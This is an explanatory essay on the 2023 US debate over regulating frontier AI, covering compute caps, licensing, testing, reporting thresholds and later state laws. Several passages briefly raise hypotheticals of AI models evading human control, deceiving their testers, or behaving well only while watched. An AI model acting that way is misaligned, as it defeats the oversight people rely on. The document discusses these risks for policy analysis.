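# Compute Caps or Capability Testing: The 2023 US Debate on Regulating Frontier AI

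## What choices did the United States face in 2023?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable yet built. In 2023 the leading example was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released that March. Only a few companies, most of them American, could afford to build such models, and no federal law dealt with them specifically. By 20 October, congressional committees had held nearly three dozen hearings on AI that year and members had introduced more than 30 bills, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a survey by the law firm Covington. Covington saw no consensus on what a general AI law should contain or how Congress should go about writing one.

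Unlike other software, frontier models raised the worry that they might give dangerous abilities to anyone who could use them. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave as examples helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented strength, producing highly persuasive disinformation, and evading human control. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not think the models then on the market had such abilities, but thought that the next generation might and that regulators should plan on it.

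### How a developer makes a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes design as the first stage, when developers decide the model's size, its data and how it will be trained. During training, which comes next, the computer processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It predicts each next token, then changes the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been better. For a frontier model, this main training run, called pre-training, uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

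Developers then adjust the model by fine-tuning it on examples of the behavior they want. They also have people compare its answers, and train it toward the ones people prefer. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used in the main run. But they cite estimates that work after the main run can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training would.

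Finally, the company puts the model to use. It can publish the parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, or it can keep them private and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) uses "release" for publishing the parameters and "deployment" for selling access or using the model in-house. People usually call both publishing and selling access "release", but the distinction determines who a law covers. A law that applied only to publishing would hardly affect OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which mostly sell access.

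A government can step in at any of these stages. Before and during training, officials can count the chips, since a run on this scale needs a data center full of them, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. After training, testers can examine the model itself, but a thief can also steal it. After release, it may be too late to undo anything. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

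### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication or one addition. The similar term FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips works. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (10^20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros).

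Nobody has to count the operations one by one. The usual estimate, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes as C ≈ 6ND, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, it does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. In the backward pass, it calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work and so adds four operations. If the training run uses a text twice, its tokens are counted both times.

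GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used the same method and reported 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations. They left out the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

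The public record is thinner for GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, some 67 times the figure for GPT-3. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, cites GPT-4 as a case where the hardware and training time come from secondhand reports, and gives such estimates a margin of error of about 31 times in either direction. Taken literally, that range extends beyond 10^26 FLOP, the figure that became central to the policy debate. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4 very probably had not. Outsiders had to infer this, though OpenAI could have checked its own records.

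A rule set at 10^26 FLOP in 2023 applied only to future models. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass that threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Hardware has grown quickly since 2023. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) counts the runs that a single site could complete in one month.

### One training run under four rules

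Suppose that in late 2023 a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Training it would take an estimated 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, about five times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs usually reach 30 to 50% of their chips' top speed. At 40%, this run would need about 95,000 A100 chips for 100 days.

Four instruments were on offer to deal with such a run.

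| Instrument | What it forbids | When it acts | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Any training run above a set amount of compute | Before and during training | How much compute a run will use, and who has enough chips for it |
| License | Training or releasing a covered model without permission | Before training, before release, or both | Enough about the developer and the model to grant or refuse |
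| Required testing | Skipping the prescribed tests | Mostly between training and release | Which tests to demand, and whether the developer ran them properly |
| Reporting requirement | Withholding the listed information | From the planning of a run onward | Which developers have something to report |

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the company may not carry out the run. It can shrink the project, for example by cutting the data to 16 trillion tokens, which would bring the total to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the cap. The inspector only has to measure the size of the run, not judge what the model could do. *Taking control* (2023) called on the United States and the United Kingdom to adopt national caps immediately. Enforcement has to be quick to be useful. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, thought that officials would have to act within weeks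 or months. The essay proposed that developers register large runs in advance, stating what they meant to train, how the previous model had done in tests, and which tests they planned for the new one.

Under a licensing system, the same run may go ahead if the government agrees. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a license to develop from a license to deploy. A company applies for a development license before training, and might have to show that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks. If the law requires only a deployment license, the company can train the model without permission and applies when it wants to offer it widely. This leaves a gap, because companies use models internally and try them on small groups well before a public launch. With either license, officials must judge the application and can refuse or later withdraw the license, so the agency needs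 people who understand the technology about as well as the applicants do.

A testing requirement lets a company train a model but requires capability evaluations before release. These test what the model can do, mostly focusing on abilities that could cause serious harm. The company may also have to arrange red-teaming, in which people or programs try to draw harmful behavior out of the model. Dealing with bad results requires a separate measure, such as an order from a regulator or a conditional pause, which is a commitment to stop if tests show a stated capability and the matching safeguards are missing. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarized a series of workshops held in the summer of 2023, thought it premature to write particular tests into law because experts had not agreed on a set. They suggested that developers first report the tests they were already running.

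Reporting is the least demanding option for the company, which sends the government the required information and continues without waiting for approval. Toner and Fist listed what a report might contain: the training compute, key facts about the data and model design, test results, and the developer's security and risk management practices. They judged reporting the option closest to ready, partly because an agency that collected such reports would learn enough to regulate more firmly later if it had to. The weakness is that if the imagined model turned out to be dangerous, the government would know sooner but would need some other legal power to act.

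Nothing prevents a legislature from combining these. A license can depend on test results, for instance, and a report can include them.

### A cap and a threshold are different rules

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies. It does not by itself forbid training, whereas a cap set at the same number forbids all training above it. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a way to identify models that might exceed any trained before, and Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, used the same figure as its reporting threshold. The company in the example would have had to report to the government under the order, but a cap at that number would have barred it from training its model.

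Heim and Koessler defend the threshold as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. They do not want regulators to use compute alone to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs, because it is a crude proxy for the model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risk.

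*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes both kinds of rule. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. States would prohibit systems above 10^24 FLOP. The draft calls both figures "thresholds", though the upper one is a cap. GPT-3 falls within the regulated range. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows, so the treaty would have banned a product already on sale.

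If the compute threshold is set too low, a reporting rule makes companies file unnecessary forms, while a cap blocks harmless models. Either rule misses dangerous models if the threshold is too high.

### Regulating uses and not models

Some participants opposed using any of the four instruments to control models and wanted the law to govern how people use AI. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes are not based on the wrench. She wanted the strictest duties for uses where errors harm people most, such as decisions on credit, housing and employment. Under a strict version of this view, the imagined company could train and sell its model without asking or telling anyone, and duties would begin when, say, a bank used it to assess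 loan applications. Montgomery did not go that far, because she also wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail and would concentrate power.

Anderljung and colleagues agreed that whether a model's output does harm can depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see during development. The same skill at writing copy serves an office newsletter and a propagandist. But they objected that rules on use do not reach everyone. A regulator can supervise banks and hospitals, but it has little power over a criminal or a hostile government with a copy of the model. Much therefore depends on whether a general-purpose model can in fact enable people who ignore the rules to do serious harm. If it cannot, rules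 on use cover most of the danger with less burden on developers, but if it can, those rules apply only after the model has been released.

### The events of 2023

- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **16 May:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and IBM's Montgomery ask a Senate subcommittee for regulation, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) reported.
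- **21 June:** Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer presents his framework for AI legislation and announces a series of closed-door forums.
- **21 July:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House; Covington counted 15 companies by October.
- **8 September:** Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce a framework that includes licensing, according to Inside Privacy (2023).
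- **13 September:** Schumer holds the first forum.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **6 December:** Schumer's forum series takes up catastrophic risk from AI.

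## How well does training compute show what a model can do?

Caps, licenses and reporting rules all need a way to identify the models they cover, and much of the 2023 debate settled on training compute. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is in turn a proxy for the harm it might cause, so a rule based on compute is only as good as those two proxies.

### Why compute appeals to regulators

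Scaling laws link training compute to capability. They are regular relationships between the compute a developer uses to train a model and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. More compute, with more parameters and data to match, brings lower loss. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks, though not smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how early models in the GPT-3 project scored close to zero on simple arithmetic before scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The link from capability to risk is weaker still. Heim and Koessler point out that risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

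Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several models from their test scores alone, then compared the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, even though Epoch had made the task easier by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model that had used 1.5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore not cover it. A hundredfold difference in training compute can distinguish models by capability, but compute is a poor guide to which of two models trained with similar amounts is better.

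Training compute has practical advantages over more direct measures of danger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much real ability.

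Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high compute threshold spares small developers such as universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, and about $7 million for 10^25. They call their rental price optimistic, and the figures leave out staff and experiments. The threshold protects small developers less as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices kept pace, the $70 million run would cost about $21 million three years later.

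### Algorithmic progress

Methods improve too, and each improvement lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose a government fixes a line at 10^24 FLOP, and suppose the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Over three years:

36 months ÷ 8 months = 4.5 halvings

2^4.5 ≈ 22.6

22.6 × 10^24 ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

After three years, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP can match a model that first took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Miotti's draft treaty set its cap at 10^24 FLOP, so at this rate, by late 2026 it would have allowed anyone to train a model about as good as GPT-4.

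The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates it as a 2.83-fold saving each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times from the falling price of running openly published models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Other recent estimates are much higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked only at models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and used subjective weights to combine the results for different levels.

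| Estimate | Yearly saving in compute | What a fixed 10^24 line admits after three years, in FLOP at the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 2× | 8 × 10^24 |
| The 2024 study | 2.83× | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 6× | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 10^27 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.2 × 10^29 |

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones over three years, and nobody knows the rate well. Ho found error bars in the published estimates that ran from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies keep their compute figures private, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Ho adds that, according to one critic, the true rate could be as low as a ninth of the estimate in one of Ho's own papers.

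Individual comparisons at least show that the effect is large. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Ho calculates from such cases that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute. Because the two models came out only a month apart, the gap reflects differences between the companies more than progress over time, and a compute threshold doesn't account for those differences.

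How long a fixed compute line stays effective also depends on where the savings come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If most savings grow with scale in this way, developers confined below a low line would gain less from new methods than the table suggests, and a cap would stay effective for longer. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the pattern to 10^23. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the rest of the savings, and small developers can benefit from better data too.

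Heim and Koessler accept that a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training gets more efficient, but they expect this to happen gradually, leaving time to update it. They also point out that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, but falling chip prices would bring more small companies above it, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models just above it are harmless. Their defense works better for a reporting threshold than for a cap. The leading companies apply new methods to their biggest training runs, so the most capable models will tend to stay above a reporting threshold even if it is not updated. Under a cap, the models developers can lawfully build become more capable every year unless the government keeps lowering the cap.

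### Narrow models and Ng's motors

A model can be dangerous in one field without being large. Epoch AI searched for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and found no disclosed examples. A model trained only on biological data that could help design a pathogen would therefore have fallen below every general-purpose compute threshold now in use. Governments can set a separate, lower threshold for a field, as the 2023 executive order did for biology, but they must know in advance which fields to worry about. Heim and Koessler leave part of this problem to other laws.

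Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared an AI model to an electric motor. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor, suited to a car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor, suited to a blender, but either could go into a faulty medical device, a laboratory making a bioweapon or an armed drone. Governments regulate medical devices and weapons but not motors. Similarly, he argued, a small model can give bad medical advice or produce disinformation just as a large one can.

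Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They say that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They think rules on hiring should deal with discrimination in hiring, and copyright and privacy duties should apply to general-purpose models of every size. They disagree with Ng about a small class of very capable models, for which they want to use compute as a first filter and tests to decide the safeguards. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the harm. In the European Union, an online platform with 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it creates.

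Ng's comparison is a persuasive objection to treating size as a measure of danger. It is a weaker objection to using size to screen models, which only requires that the most dangerous general models be mostly large. Motors also differ from models in a way that matters for the worst cases, because someone who builds a weapon around a motor has to supply the expertise, while the fear about frontier models is that they will supply it.

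Ng proposed a different filter, the number of people an application reaches. He would have demanded more transparency from a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than from a project testing on 100. This filter works well for disinformation, and large companies can afford the paperwork. But while a model is still in training, nobody knows how many users it will have, and a terrorist group needs only one copy to do harm. Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users alongside compute once a model has been released.

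### Compute spent after the main run

When Congress debated the issue in 2023, nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the usual ratio of pre-training to later training at 100 to 1. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI estimates that such techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending on pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

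Models like o1 also perform better when they have longer to think while in use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a training compute threshold doesn't count this. Dozens of small models working in parallel might together be as dangerous as one large model, without any of them coming near the threshold. Their best example is OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out a few months after the full-size o1 and matched it in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI believes that training o1 took more than 10^25 FLOP and that training the mini models took less. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore probably covered o1 but not o3-mini, even though the two had similar skills in the subjects that matter for cyberattacks.

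Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute, because later training added so little and developers repeat fine-tuning so often that recounting each time would be burdensome. The case for ignoring later training was weaker a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that industry observers then put it at 10 to 20% of the total and expected the share to rise. Counting all training up to release would address this. The only remedy Heim and Koessler offer for thinking time is testing. They want evaluators to apply the available enhancements before judging what a model can do, and to repeat the tests periodically as the enhancements improve.

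### Distillation, splitting and counting

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capability of a language model called BERT and needed about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Under a reporting rule, the government would normally learn of the large model before anyone made small copies of it. A cap would stop developers from building the large model in the country but would not affect copies of a foreign one. To address this gap, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included models with capabilities similar to a larger model's if the compute for them cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

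Distillation is one of several cases in which nobody can say how much compute a model used until a lawyer has settled what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list others:

- If a large model writes the training data for a small one, does the compute for writing it count?
- When a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the lost hours count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does its training ever end?
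- If a covered model invents a cheaper method, is the next model, which uses that method, covered as well?

Each of these questions has several reasonable answers, and different states may choose different ones. Suppose the imaginary company from the previous section, which trimmed its pre-training to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, does later training that makes up 10% of the total. The whole project then uses about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, so the company is under a 10^26 limit if only pre-training counts but over it if later training counts too.

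A developer could also split the work, for instance by training a base model to just below the compute threshold and having a partner continue. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, anticipated this and would have counted any covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a new covered model. The EU's AI Act adds up the compute used across stages, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

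Heim and Koessler are not very concerned about the details of measuring compute, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year and a frontier developer soon passes any threshold by a wide margin. That is reasonable for a threshold, but under a cap, everyone who wanted the best lawful model would train right up to the limit, where every rule for counting compute would matter.

### How the lines have fared

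When GPT-4 was released in March 2023, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute covered roughly the leading model only. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 disclosed models above that threshold and another 22 that might be. They included models from France and Saudi Arabia and several from China. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

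Far fewer models are known to have passed 10^26. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with fairly high confidence. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it thinks the figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall on either side of the threshold. In a summary that links to data from July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. More models may have passed 10^26, because leading companies rarely publish the figures that would settle the count. Epoch AI had projected about 30 by the start of 2027. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

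Newer flagship models do not always use more compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was much larger but did not clearly beat its rivals.

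Epoch AI considered the drop in training compute for GPT-5 temporary. It said that OpenAI was in a hurry, that post-training gave better returns for the money, and that nobody yet knew how to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. The longer trend supports that view, since Epoch AI's November 2026 figures still show training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Compute has been a good guide over a decade to which models are the most capable, although over a year or two the model trained with the most compute has sometimes not been the best.

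### What the laws use now

| Law | Compute line | Who has the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of models above the line | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute | Developers of such models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In effect since January 2026 |
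| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European threshold is the lowest and comes closest to what Heim and Koessler recommend. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

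SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics said that falling prices would bring ever smaller companies over its compute threshold, so legislators limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, a training run just above 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so the bill would not have covered it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost and could miss smaller, specialized models that were just as dangerous.

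California's next attempt, SB 53, kept the threshold at 10^26 operations and mainly required transparency. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. According to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

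A federal executive order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but states have continued to regulate AI. New York opened its AI safety registration portal in November 2026, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

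### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and decide which developers to regulate without looking at their models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier, and those companies change far more slowly than their models. A lawmaker with no technical training can follow a company's budget more easily than changes in training methods.

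They also argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a rival government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also use a model internally to trade on financial markets, combined with other software that makes the whole system riskier than its parts. Rules about the properties of models would not cover such conduct. American law already regulates banks and insurers as whole companies, because a bank can quickly make a sound product risky by running itself badly. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

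A spending threshold avoids disputes over what counts as training but creates disputes over what counts as AI research, and companies can arrange their accounts to stay below it, just as they can arrange training runs to stay below a compute threshold. Both kinds of threshold also rely on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive to build. If methods improve as fast as Ho thinks, a company spending far less than $1 billion could soon match today's frontier models without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may need to change the spending threshold, though less often than a compute threshold.

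California and New York combine two tests, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to set how much each must do. Revenue is a less direct sign of frontier work than spending. A start-up that raised several billion dollars and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had anything to sell would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test immediately, but New York's heavier duties would not apply until its revenue reached the state's threshold.

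## How would a cap on training compute work, and would it help?

In 2023, several people proposed limits on the largest training runs. The proposals differed in how long the limit would last, whether it would change over time, and what would happen to existing models.

### A pause, a falling ceiling and a treaty

The least demanding proposal was the open letter of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The letter gave no compute figure, and OpenAI had not published one for GPT-4, so another company could not have known for certain whether its next training run would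 exceed the limit. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also did not explain how anyone would check compliance.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the leading companies carried on. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them. He described executives as locked in a "race to the bottom".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, thought six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, published in the magazine TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) estimated that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ceiling on the compute that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train a model. States would lower the ceiling over the years as training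 methods improved. They would also track all sales of GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of GPUs, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He considered one exception, for models trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it caused complications.

Andrea Miotti's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review these limits, and Miotti expected the limits to fall as methods improved. An international agency, which the parties would negotiate later, could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. Any country could leave on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary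 events had put its supreme interests at risk.

### What the treaty would have made illegal

Article II of the draft goes beyond training and would require each state to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 was well over this limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it and, on a literal reading, erase its parameters. Even everyday uses of GPT-4, such as drafting letters, would have been illegal.

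This went much further than the open letter, which left GPT-4 alone. In *What's in a Pause?*, written for an online debate that September, David Manheim (2023) reported widespread agreement that nobody would withdraw current systems. Miotti and Akash Wasil argued for the cap in *Taking control*, where they described 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". That description was loose, since paying ChatGPT subscribers were using GPT-4 by then.

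Another problem is the treaty's wording, which defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, or calculations on numbers stored as 32 binary digits. Developers usually train large models with 16-bit or even smaller numbers because it is faster, so a company could argue that its frontier training run used hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines them. A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of the compute used to train it, but someone would have to decide what counts as human-level.

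*Taking control* allows one exception to the ban on training above the cap, a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Scientists from the member countries would study how to control powerful systems, working in closed facilities on an isolated network. This would keep safety research going during the ban, but it would also give one institution a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Yudkowsky's refusal of all exceptions is harsher but easier to trust in this respect.

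### The argument for limiting compute

Supporters of a cap argue that a model can become dangerous before its developer releases it, through theft or internal use. People who expect humans to lose control of AI also fear that a capable enough model might deceive its testers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for stopping early on practical grounds. Once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, they argue, governments have to police every computer that could run it, which is far more intrusive than policing the few that could have trained it.

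Advocates also argue that nobody can tell in advance which run will produce such a model, and that testing cannot solve this problem. According to *Taking control*, a testing regime would need a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, and neither exists. Users keep discovering new abilities in models that millions of people already have. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch a kind of failure that the testers have not thought of.

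Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, disputed this pessimism in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that abilities that seem to appear suddenly grow gradually when researchers measure them properly. Developers can also read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all those numbers toward the behavior the developer rewards, so Belrose thought it would almost certainly weaken any secret plan the model had. Critics replied that training might only teach a model to behave well while people are watching, and the two sides remained in disagreement.

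The last factual claim is that governments can control compute. Anyone who learns a training method can copy it, but chips are physical objects that a state can count and withhold, and two groups cannot use the same chip at full speed at the same time. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that three firms supply the fast memory those processors need.

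Someone who accepts all of this must still decide whether the danger is great enough to justify a cap. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told senators that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems want what people want. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) wrote that a solution might take several generations of research. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. To someone who puts the chance well below 1%, a cap would seem to sacrifice a great deal for little benefit.

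The argument supports some limit but doesn't establish where to put it. Miotti and Wasil defended 10^24 FLOP by citing a 1998 forecast of when computers would match the human brain, GPT-4's high exam scores, and predictions by AI executives that human-level AI was near. None of these connects 10^24 FLOP to a particular danger. Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later and say that nobody knows how much training compute would be dangerous. Developers have since trained dozens of models above 10^25 FLOP, and none has caused the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. In hindsight, 10^24 was lower than it needed to be in 2023. Advocates would answer that they set it low on purpose, because they expected no second chance after the first serious mistake.

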